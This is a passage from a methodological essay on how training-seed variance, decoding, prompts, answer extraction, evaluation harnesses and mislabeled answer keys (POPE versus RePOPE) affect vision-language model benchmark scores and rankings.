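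Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the last digit of a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose sum in a common 16-bit format depends on the order. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run, even when the seed is fixed.

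Training can turn these tiny differences into large ones. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice, changing one starting weight between runs by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the training data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten points. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.1%, although the models themselves still differed.

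Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 models for each source of randomness. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points when only the GPU library's low-level operations varied, and 0.26 when all the sources varied. Researchers can make a run repeatable by switching off the variation in that library, though this slows its operations by about 15%. They still would not know what score another seed would have produced.

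### Scattered changes and shifts of the whole score

Two training runs differ on many more questions than their scores suggest. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images, but most of these differences cancelled out in the total score.

A paired comparison of methods A and B accounts for retraining variation that changes answers independently from question to question. The changed answers appear among the questions that only one model got right, and they increase the standard error. The comparison does not account for a shift that affects many questions at once, such as when a training run happens to make a model more likely to answer yes.

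SR's ScienceQA results suggest that such shifts occur. If answers changed independently between runs, a model that scores 83% on 4,241 questions would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points. The two-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 had a standard deviation of 1.88 points, even with the same seed. Question-by-question results from one run of each method would not reveal this variation, so researchers have to train more than once.

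### Larger models and cloze scoring

SR checked whether larger models are more confident in their answers and therefore steadier, and found that they were not. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 varied more than the smaller version on GQA, SEED-Bench and several other tests. On POPE, the largest InternVL2.5 had deviations of 0.15 to 0.21 with different seeds but 0.48 to 0.62 with the same seed, although one would expect less variation with the same seed.

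SR suggests that the larger LLaVA may overfit or be more sensitive to the last stage of training. Summers and Dinneen found instability in networks with more than one layer, and greater size does not remove it. But some of the pattern may be chance, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one from 0.18 to 0.86. When two standard deviations are each measured from five runs, one must be about three times the other for the difference to be significant. SR highlights a rise on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 0.74 for the largest InternVL2.5, but this falls just short of significance.

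SR also tried cloze scoring, which does not ask the model for an option's letter. The software instead calculates how probable the model finds each option's text as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable one as the answer. The results were mixed:

- **SEED-Bench:** the average score fell from 66.4 to 48.6, and the standard deviation rose from 0.32 to 0.82.
- **TextVQA:** the average fell from 58.3 to 27.4, and the deviation rose from 0.26 to 0.38.
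- **POPE and ScienceQA:** SR reports smaller deviations, for example 0.30 instead of 0.57 on POPE random.

The improvement on POPE and ScienceQA is doubtful, because SR's main results give different figures for ordinary scoring. In those results, LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 87.14 on POPE random with a deviation of 0.27, nearly the same as the 87.18 and 0.30 for cloze scoring. The figures for the two scoring methods are similarly close on the other POPE splits and ScienceQA.

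### How many runs a half-point gain needs

Suppose that a new training method scores 0.5 points higher than an old one, with one run of each, and that both have a seed deviation of 0.3 points. The variances of the two runs add, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.3 × √2 = 0.42

and the gain is 0.5/0.42, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Two runs of the same method would differ by at least this much, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time.

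With *k* runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 0.3 × √(2/*k*). The last column of the table applies when researchers have to estimate the seed deviation from the same runs and get 0.3.

| Runs of each method | Standard deviation of the difference | A 0.5-point gain in standard deviations | Smallest significant gain, deviation known | Smallest significant gain, deviation estimated |
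|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.83 | Not possible |
| 3 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 3.7 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

If the standard deviation between runs is already known, a measured gain of 0.5 points is statistically significant with three runs of each method. If it is not known, five runs of each are needed. To detect a true gain of that size 80% of the time, researchers would need about seven runs of each. One run in *Perturb, Repair, Verify* took 11 hours on eight GPUs, so 14 such runs would take almost a week. Extra runs do not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

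Four of the reinforcement learning methods that *PEAR* compared scored within 0.7 points of each other on POPE. If the standard deviation across seeds is also about 0.3 points there, four runs of a single method would span 0.6 points on average.

Some gains are clearly larger than seed variation. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, the average MMBench score over three runs was 0.95 points higher than the original model's, a gain of about five times the standard error of that average. The POPE gain of 0.07 points was only slightly larger than its standard error.

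### Methods that need no training

Supporters of controlled comparisons can reply that seed variation does not matter when both methods need no training and use the same copy of a model. Liu and Wu, for example, list FastV as having zero trained parameters. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025), which proposes a method to reduce hallucination, ran all its comparisons on a single GPU, with models that always pick the most likely next word, so that others could reproduce the results.

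This reply is correct for a claim about that copy of the model. But a paper usually claims more broadly that method B works better on models of this kind, and the shared copy comes from a single training run. Method B might suit that copy's weights and lose its lead on a retrained copy. Researchers could check this by applying both methods to several trained copies. Results on several different models are also useful evidence.

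### Asking the same model again

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It can then pick the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Above zero, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, the model outputs "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84% of the time at 0.5.

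For open models that give short answers, greedy decoding removes most of the variation. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) repeated a test at temperature zero and found that three open models behaved identically every time, while GPT-4o's accuracy varied slightly. Companies that host models process requests from many users together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the mix of requests can change the rounding in the model's calculations. This may make a different word the most probable.

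Retraining a model can change its score much more than repeating the test on the same trained model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to new tasks with only a few examples. Testing the same trained version three times with random sampling moved the score by at most 0.51 points, while retraining with other seeds gave a standard deviation of 12 to 43% of the average score. Training on so few examples is probably unusually unstable.

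Models that reason before they answer tend to vary more between runs, because they write thousands of words and one early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was the most probable next word in one run, at 49.75%, against 43.91% for "have". In another run, rounding put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. They tested models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and settings. On a mathematics test with 30 questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points for one reasoning model and 1.7 for an ordinary model of similar size. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviations were only 1.0 and 0.8, so the small number of questions explains much of the variation on the first test.

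Scores on questions about images show similar variation. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test of visual illusions and anomalies, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 30.8% and 40.2% on one category across five runs. Its scores on another category varied less, from 91.4% to 93.2%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how reliably current models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. A model's main score is the estimated chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The nine best models scored 83 to 97% on text-only families but 64 to 89% on families with images.

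This rule penalizes occasional errors heavily. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%). Errors were clustered, however. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all questions and tries, it would have solved only about 70% of the families instead of 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

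More reasoning made the answers more reliable, mostly on tasks that did not depend on vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The same models would probably be more consistent on POPE or GQA, because Kelly and colleagues built their test only from questions that at least one model had failed.

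## Prompts, answer parsing and evaluation software

Published POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 81.6 to 85.9, even though every team can download the same weights. Retraining cannot explain a difference between scores for the same weights. The difference more likely comes from the many choices a team makes when running the test and computing the score. Most of these choices are set by default in the evaluation harness, and results tables rarely list them.

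### The steps of an evaluation

1. The team picks a version and a split of the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LMMs-Eval*, the paper on a harness of that name, list 4,377 entries for the English dev split of MMBench, while the revised dev split has only about 1,290 questions. The larger number fits the first version of the test if each rotation of the options is a separate entry.
2. The software resizes the images. The settings in *PEAR* enlarge any image with fewer than 1,003,520 pixels. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a common size in COCO, grows to more than three times its area. In models like Qwen2.5-VL, a larger image produces more visual tokens, so a team with a lower minimum gives the model fewer tokens to work with.
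3. The software puts the question into a prompt, often with a suffix that asks for a certain kind of reply. On GQA, a typical suffix asks for a single word or phrase, because exact match gives no credit for a full sentence. The software may also add the model's chat template, which marks where the user's text starts and ends.
4. On multiple-choice tests, the software puts the options in one order, or in several orders under CircularEval.
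5. The model writes a reply. The team sets the temperature and the maximum length, and a low maximum can cut off a model that reasons before it states its answer.
6. The software extracts an answer from the reply.
7. The software computes a metric, such as F1 or accuracy on POPE. *PEAR* reports MME as a percentage of 2,800 points, so the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a score of 81.58 instead of 2,284. A difference of 0.1 in that column is 2.8 MME points.
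8. The team averages the results. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, explain that their public leaderboard gives the average of the English and Chinese test splits of MMBench. Most models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse in Chinese, so this average is usually lower than the English score that papers report.

### One model's POPE scores

The table shows POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B without any added method.

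| Source | Score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* | 85.9 | Probably F1 on all three splits |
| Zhang and colleagues | 85.87 | F1 on all 9,000 questions |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 84.8 | Average F1 of the three splits, calculated from their counts |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 82.2 | F1 on the adversarial split |
| *RVSD* | 81.6 | Average F1 |

The choice of split explains part of the spread. By Jayakumar and Thilak's counts, the same model has an F1 of 87.1 on the random split, 85.0 on the popular and 82.2 on the adversarial. How the splits are combined hardly matters, since pooling all 9,000 answers gives 84.7 and averaging the three F1 scores gives 84.8. Jayakumar and Thilak used a memory-saving version of the model, which may be why their average is about a point below the top two scores.

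The *RVSD* score is also an average, so the choice of one split cannot explain why it is more than four points below the top. The gap may come from decoding, since *RVSD* changes how a model selects its words, and papers on such methods sometimes use random sampling as the baseline, which tends to lower scores. It may also come from a different set of images. Even the improved score in *RVSD*, 85.0, is lower than the score that the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B gets in LMMs-Eval. A reader who combined the two tables would conclude that the method made the model worse, although it may well help under the conditions of that paper.

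The standard version of POPE has 9,000 questions, but some copies of its random split have 2,910 questions instead of 3,000. If the missing 90 are all questions whose answer is no, a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 68.0 on that split instead of 66.7, but LLaVA-1.5-7B gains only about 0.1 points.

A larger version of POPE has 27,000 questions, 9,000 each for images from COCO, GQA and A-OKVQA, another set of questions about photographs. Li and colleagues used an automatic tool, SEEM, to find the objects in the images when they extended POPE to GQA and A-OKVQA. They also tried SEEM on COCO, where they could compare it with human annotations. On the adversarial split, InstructBLIP's F1 fell from 78.5 with human annotations to 72.0 with SEEM's, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 71.4 to 62.7. LLaVA's fell only from 67.0 to 66.4, which moved it ahead of MiniGPT-4. An average over 27,000 questions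 is therefore not comparable with one over 9,000, even if both are labelled "POPE".

Scores on the other tests also vary. LMMs-Eval reports 1,859.0 points on MME for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reports 1,810.4 for LLaVA-1.5. If both are totals for the same model, seven more correct answers in the smallest subtasks could account for the difference of about 49 points.

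*An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* reports a higher MMBench score for a compressed LLaVA-1.5-7B than for the uncompressed model. This may be because one score comes from CircularEval and the other from a single pass. Single-pass scoring raises the uncompressed model's score on the dev split by about 11 points compared with CircularEval.

### POPE's test of four wordings

Li and colleagues checked whether POPE scores depend on question wording by asking LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, the same questions phrased in four ways.

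| Wording | F1 |
|---|---|
| Is there a (object) in the image? | 68.65 |
| Can you see a (object) in the image? | 67.58 |
| Does the image contain a (object)? | 66.83 |
| Have you noticed a (object) in the image? | 66.67 |

The standard deviation is only 0.78 points, but the best and worst wordings differ by two points, a larger difference than four of the six gains that Jayakumar and Thilak collected from recent papers. LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything, so repeating the experiment on a model that answers yes about half the time would test POPE's stability much better.

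### Does the prompt change rankings?

The most detailed evidence on prompts comes from benchmarks other than these four. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 prompts on ten vision-language models. They used MMStar (1,500 multiple-choice questions about images), MMMU-Pro (university-level problems) and MVBench (questions about videos), though they ran two models only on MMStar. The prompts differed in layout, length, spelling and tone, and some asked the model to reason step by step or offered it a reward. For some models, the prompt changed accuracy by up to 15 points.

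Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from prompts that no evaluator would use. When told to act as a careless student, GPT-4o fell from 53.5% to 28.3% on MMStar, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 51.5% to 20.1%. These two models were following the instruction, whereas the accuracy of most of the open models changed little.

Small layout changes are more relevant to a results table. Seven of the prompts contain the same instruction, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly," and differ only in the option labels and the instruction's position. The table gives the gap on MMStar for two pairs of open models with similar scores.

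| Layout | InternVL2.5-8B minus LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B minus Molmo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Options labeled "A." | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Options labeled "(A)" | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Options labeled "Option A:" | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| "Question:" before the question | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| "Question:" and "Options:" as headings | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Instruction before the question | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Instruction between question and options | 2.3 | 1.7 |

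The order never reverses in these seven layouts, but the gap varies a lot. Adding "Question:" turned a tie between Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B into a 4.5-point lead for Qwen2-VL-7B, mostly because its own score rose by 3.4 points. Random variation explains little of this change, since repeated runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation below 0.3 points and the open models' scores are averages of three runs.

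Less common prompt layouts did reverse the two models' ranking. InternVL2.5-8B led LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 4.8 points when the prompt was in JSON, but trailed it by 2.6 points with a terse layout ending in "BEST OPTION:".

Rankings changed most when a prompt allowed some models to reason. On MMStar, GPT-4o came sixth of the ten models when told simply to give a letter. With a prompt that set out three steps of reasoning, it scored 64.8% and came second, while InternVL2.5-8B scored almost the same with both prompts (62.5% and 62.6%). The comparison was not quite even, because Ismithdeen and colleagues adapted the end of many prompts to the kind of model. Apparently, the commercial models could write out their reasoning and put the letter in the last line, while the open models still had to reply with only a letter.

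*PARC* (2025) tested 22 vision-language models by changing both the text and the image. All were sensitive to prompts, but they handled simple rephrasing, such as turning a question into an instruction, better than changes that altered the right answer. Verbose rewording was among the most disruptive changes to the text, so a long, elaborate prompt may lower scores even if its meaning is clear.

Methods A and B in the invented example share a base model, so a change of prompt will probably affect them more similarly than it affects InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. But a method that drops visual tokens or retrains the model may change how the model responds to a prompt suffix, and researchers can check this only by running both methods with several prompts.

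### Rules and language models as answer extractors

Liu and colleagues extract answers on MMBench in two steps. They first use rules to search the reply for an option letter. If there is no match, they give GPT-4 the question, the options and the reply, and GPT-4 matches the reply to one of the options. If no option fits, GPT-4 returns the letter Z, which counts as wrong.

Their 2024 figures show how much the second step could matter for models of that time. The scores are for a single pass on the dev split.

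| Model | Replies that the rules could parse | Accuracy with rules only | Accuracy with GPT-4 as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9 | 63.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5 | 79.5 | 15.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 85.7% | 47.9 | 56.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5 | 85.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96.0% | 82.0 | 85.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 97.5% | 81.8 | 82.6 | 0.8 |

The rules could parse more than 99% of the replies from the LLaVA models, so GPT-4 could add at most one point to their scores. The extractor changed the ranking of the three strongest models in the table. Gemini-Pro-V was 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4V with rules only, but 2.5 points behind with GPT-4 as extractor.

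The extractor also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to read about 420 replies that the rules could not parse. GPT-4 chose the same option as the volunteers 91.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-Max about 85%. Since the rules failed on 8.2% of GPT-4V's replies, GPT-4's 8.5% disagreement rate would affect about 0.7% of all GPT-4V's answers, compared with 1.2% for one of the weaker extractors. For VisualGLM, the figures would be 3.0% and 5.3%. These estimates assume that the extractor does equally well on every model's replies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice among good extractors has little effect on scores, which is right for most of these models but less so for one that often ignores the format.

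If two methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B both leave the reply format unchanged, extraction errors should be negligible. A team can check this by counting the replies that the extraction rules fail to parse under each method.

Yes-or-no tests also require extracting an answer from the model's reply. Li and colleagues admit that their rules for POPE may misjudge replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no". For example, if a model is asked whether there is a dog in the image and replies, "Two dogs are lying on the grass," MME's original rule would count the reply as wrong, while a language model used to parse it would classify it as a yes.

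Format problems still affect results in 2026. In *PEAR*, Vision-SR1-7B scores 33.7 on MMStar, while the other ten models of its size score between 57.7 and 62.1. Its scores on MME, POPE and MMMU, a test of university-level problems, are close to those of the others. Most plausibly, the software could not read many of its replies on MMStar. The low MMStar score lowers its average over the four tests to 64.4, the lowest in the group. With a score of 61 on MMStar, its average would have been 71.2, close to most of the others.

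*PEAR* describes a fallback for unreadable replies, but only on MMMU. If the standard rules could not find an answer in a 7B model's reply, GPT-4o judged whether the reply was correct. *PEAR* applied this to all the 7B models, which keeps the comparison among them fair. It did not do so for the 3B models, so the MMMU scores for the two sizes come from slightly different procedures.

### Is prompt sensitivity really a scoring problem?

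Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven language models on six text-only tests, with 12 prompts per test. For the multiple-choice tests, they compared two scoring methods. In the first, software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the second, the model writes a reply and another language model judges whether it matches the reference answer.

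On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points under the first method and 0.5 points under the second. Model rankings also varied less across prompts under the second method. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two prompts put the models in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For four open models, the average correlation over all pairs of prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

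Rules can be an alternative to using a language model as judge. On MATH, a test of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognize equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether they used the rules or the judge. Good rules should be enough for yes-or-no questions, because the possible answers are much simpler than algebra.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong for small score gaps. On multiple-choice tests, one method uses the model's probabilities and the other uses the text it writes, so the improvement does not come only from more lenient matching. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the rank correlation for the four open models was still only 0.50 with the judge.

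Even on ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% and Ministral-8B 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point across prompts, so the gap between them could easily change with the prompt. Human readers also checked the replies to 300 questions across the six tests. For 27% of the questions, a model was right with some prompts and wrong with others.

Ismithdeen and colleagues' results also suggest that rigid scoring is only part of the explanation. Their answer extraction agreed with a human reader more than 99% of the time for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B on MMStar, yet GPT-4o still scored 11 points higher with the prompt that had three steps of reasoning than with the plain prompt. Better extraction would not remove that difference, because the model actually answered more questions correctly when it could reason first.

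### VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval

Harnesses exist partly to remove these differences. Zhang and colleagues built LMMs-Eval because developers were testing their models with their own scripts, which differed in how they prepared data, processed replies and calculated scores. LMMs-Eval runs many models on many tests with a single command, and logs the settings and every reply so others can check the scores. In 2024 it covered more than 50 tests and about 30 model versions.

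VLMEvalKit has grown to more than 450 model configurations and more than 330 tests, according to a 2026 revision of its paper. VLMEvalKit always has the model write a reply and never compares the probabilities of the answer options, because Duan and colleagues want the evaluation to resemble real use. Liu and colleagues use the same approach and ran their MMBench evaluations with VLMEvalKit. LMMs-Eval supports both written replies and probability comparisons, depending on the test.

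The two harnesses describe the four tests as follows.

| Test | LMMs-Eval (2024) | VLMEvalKit |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 12,578 questions from the balanced test-dev split, accuracy | Rules for matching short answers |
| MME | 2,374 questions, perception and cognition together | Rules first, then a language model if the team chooses |
| POPE | 9,000 questions, one F1 score | As for MME |
| MMBench | 4,377 entries for English dev, 6,666 for test | Rules first, then a language model; CircularEval optional; leaderboard uses version 1.1 |

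A paper therefore needs to report more than the name of the harness. In VLMEvalKit, a team can switch the language model and CircularEval on or off. Developers can also replace the standard prompt with their own for a particular model and test, so two models in the same VLMEvalKit table may have received different prompts. The 2026 revision mentions a series of corrections to answer extraction, so the same settings can give different scores in different versions of the software.

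A standard pipeline can still give some models meaningless scores. In LMMs-Eval's results, Qwen-VL-Chat scores 1.7% on RealWorldQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score far higher. The format of the model's replies almost certainly caused the low score.

A less obvious case involves two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, that differ mainly in their language model. One uses Mistral and the other uses Vicuna. They score within a point of each other on POPE and TextVQA, but the Mistral version scores 55.0 on GQA and 28.8 on ScienceQA, while the Vicuna version scores 64.2 and 73.2. The Mistral version may be worse at the reasoning GQA requires, but the gap varies so much across tests that a mismatch between its replies and the scoring rules seems more likely. Reading a sample of the logged replies would show which explanation is right.

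Evaluation harnesses can agree closely with published scores. LMMs-Eval gives LLaVA-1.5-7B 61.97 on GQA and 85.87 on POPE, while *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* gives 61.9 and 85.9. For a well-known model that follows the expected format, harnesses may differ by a tenth of a point or less.

### One prompt for all models or the best prompt for each

Zhang and colleagues favor a common setup, as the MME and MMBench papers do. They argue that researchers have to fix one setup when they compare models, though they do not think any setup is best. A common prompt prevents developers from searching for the wording that favors their own model, which Ismithdeen and colleagues say happens often.

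The case against using the same prompt for every model is that it favors some models over others. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that open models generally did best with short prompts that asked for a letter, while commercial models did better when they had room to reason. Someone who wants to know what a model can do for a careful user would rather see each model tested with a prompt that suits it, which VLMEvalKit's custom prompt option allows.

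Choosing the best prompt after seeing the test scores inflates the result. In the POPE experiment, LLaVA's average over the four wordings was 67.4 and its best score was 68.65. If one team reported the best score and another reported the average, their results for the same model would differ by 1.2 points. This is a particular risk in papers on methods, because researchers usually spend more time adjusting their own method than the ones they compare it with. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing prompts on other questions, for example on MMBench dev if they report the test split.

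As a third option, Ismithdeen and colleagues propose averaging scores over many prompts after removing the highest and lowest 10%. The result depends less on any one wording, but it still depends on which prompts are in the set. InternVL2.5-1B scores 50.0% on MMStar with the plain prompt and 43.6% on this average, largely because the set includes long, elaborate prompts that a small model handles poorly. Few people who deploy such a model would use these prompts.

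Which prompt to use depends on the comparison. For methods A and B, which share a base model, using the same prompt is the fairer starting point, and testing three or four ordinary variants would show whether the lead depends on that prompt. For two products from different companies, using each developer's recommended prompt is more informative, as long as the developer did not choose it using the test itself.

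### What a results table has to state

A reader who wants to compare a score with one from another paper needs to know the following:

- the version of the test, the split and the number of questions
- the exact prompt, including any suffix, and whether every model received the same one
- the minimum and maximum image size
- the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and the number of replies per question
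- the extraction rules, the language model that handles the remaining replies (if any), and the share of replies that neither could parse
- the metric and the way of averaging over splits, subtasks or languages
- the name and version of the harness, with any settings that differ from the default

Most of these details fit in a caption. The caption for method B's MMBench score could read: "MMBench 1.1, English dev split, CircularEval; VLMEvalKit with default prompt and image size; one reply per question at temperature zero; GPT-4 for replies that the rules cannot parse (0.3% for A, 0.4% for B)." The software version and full prompts can go in an appendix.

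The table should also mark any scores copied from other papers. *PEAR*, for example, states that the results for one of its 3B baselines come from that method's original paper, while the other methods' scores come from its own evaluation. Without such a note, readers will assume that every row comes from the same procedure and may attribute a score difference caused by software to the method.

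## Wrong labels in the answer keys

Some of the reference answers are wrong, so two methods can be ranked in the wrong order even when they share a prompt, a harness and extraction rules. How much harm a wrong label does depends on whether it affects all models alike.

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with how models answer. A model that is truly right on a share *p* of the questions then scores

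measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

because on a wrongly labeled question only a wrong answer earns credit. A perfect model scores 1 − *e*, and on average the gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With 6% wrong labels, the ceiling is 94% and a true gap of 0.6 points becomes about 0.53. The better model still tends to come out ahead.

Errors that favor one answering habit are worse. Most of POPE's wrong labels mark an absent object as present, so a model that says yes too readily gets credit for some of its hallucinations.

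### What the relabeling of POPE found

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine POPE's 500 photographs and agree on a label of yes, no or ambiguous for each question. The percentages below are theirs, and the counts are calculated from their results tables.

| Questions | Label confirmed | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes (shared by the three splits) | 1,154 (76.9%) | 139 (9.3%) | 207 (13.8%) |
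| Answer no, random | 1,476 (98.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 19 (1.3%) |
| Answer no, popular | 1,395 (93.0%) | 39 (2.6%) | 66 (4.4%) |
| Answer no, adversarial | 1,358 (90.5%) | 33 (2.2%) | 109 (7.3%) |

Over the three splits together, 1.7% of the no-labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

The wrong yes-labels mostly involve lookalikes or related objects. COCO's annotators marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong no-labels come from objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. Some annotators counted a teddy bear as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car, and others did not.

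POPE's question selection probably explains much of the imbalance. Each photograph has questions about three of the marked kinds of object, so many of the wrongly marked ones are included. An overlooked object is one of roughly 75 unmarked kinds, so three random draws will seldom include it. Five errors in 1,500 random draws suggest about one overlooked kind of object for every four photographs (5/1,500 × 75 = 0.25). The 139 wrongly marked objects average 0.28 per photograph, so the annotators may have made both mistakes about equally often. Questions in the popular and adversarial splits are about objects that are likely to be in the scene, so they include more of the overlooked ones.

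### How the ranking changed

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored the same 17 models again. The table shows some of the largest changes in average F1.

| Model | Rank on POPE | F1 on POPE | Rank on RePOPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 90.1 | 10 | 91.3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 89.9 | 1 | 94.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 89.7 | 12 | 91.1 |
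| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 89.3 | 16 | 89.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 88.7 | 2 | 94.1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 87.4 | 4 | 92.9 |

The top 13 models on POPE lie within 2.2 points of each other, so modest changes in score were enough to reorder them. Of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 models, 66 changed order on RePOPE, so the POPE ranking predicts the RePOPE order of a random pair barely better than chance.

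InternVL2.5-26B and InternVL2.5-78B show how this happened. The counts are averages over the three splits.

| | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects confirmed, POPE | 1,402.0 | 1,246.0 | 156.0 |
| False alarms, POPE | 216.7 | 64.0 | 152.7 |
| Real objects confirmed, RePOPE | 1,167.7 | 1,101.3 | 66.4 |
| False alarms, RePOPE | 214.7 | 60.0 | 154.7 |

On POPE, the 26B model confirmed 156 more objects than the other model and raised 153 more false alarms, which put it 1.4 F1 points ahead. With the new labels, it still had as many extra false alarms, but its lead in confirmed objects shrank by more than half, and it fell 2.8 points behind.

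Results on the random split show that some of that advantage came from yes answers that POPE had wrongly counted as correct. After relabeling, the 26B model's false alarms on this split rose from 60 to 111. Relabeling questions originally labeled no can only remove false alarms, so at least 51 of the 111 must be yes answers to the 139 questions whose label changed from yes to no. The 78B model's false alarms rose from 12 to 33, so it said yes to at most 33 of the same 139 questions.

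This is also why false alarms nearly doubled on the random split for most models. Models had few false alarms there under the old labels, and the 139 corrected questions added many. On the adversarial split, false alarms fell slightly (from 361 to 317 for the 26B model) because some of the objects counted as hallucinations were in the picture or were ambiguous.

The adversarial ranking therefore changed less, and the same five models made up the top five under both sets of labels. On the random split, the four models that had led on POPE dropped to fourth, fifth, sixth and fifteenth.

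Method B's 0.6-point lead on POPE could come from 15 extra yes answers to the 139 wrongly labeled questions, all of them hallucinations.

### The ceiling

A model that agreed with every RePOPE label would still lose points under POPE's original answer key. On the random split, its answers would differ from the original key on 144 (139 + 5) of the 2,774 unambiguous questions, for an accuracy of 94.8%. It would score 93.5% on the popular split and 93.6% on the adversarial one, so its average accuracy would be about 94%.

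If the same model matched the old labels on half of the ambiguous questions, its score would fall further, to about 90% on all 9,000 questions. The best average accuracy among the 17 models was 90.5%. Near this level, a higher POPE score may reflect closer agreement with COCO's annotators, including their mistakes, rather than fewer hallucinations.

As a model improves, bad labels account for a larger share of its remaining errors. InternVL2.5-26B missed 98 objects on POPE but only 9 on the random split of RePOPE, so at least 89 of the 98 misses were on questions with wrong or ambiguous labels. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) examined questions that a small model had answered with at least 98% confidence after one look at the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. RePOPE reverses the label for 137 of them and drops another 41 as ambiguous.

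*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. About 11% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but the share rises to 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong. Tests built from older collections can also have more errors than the original. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that error rates in tests derived from ImageNet were 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet itself. POPE also takes its labels from an older collection, COCO.

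### How far to trust the corrections

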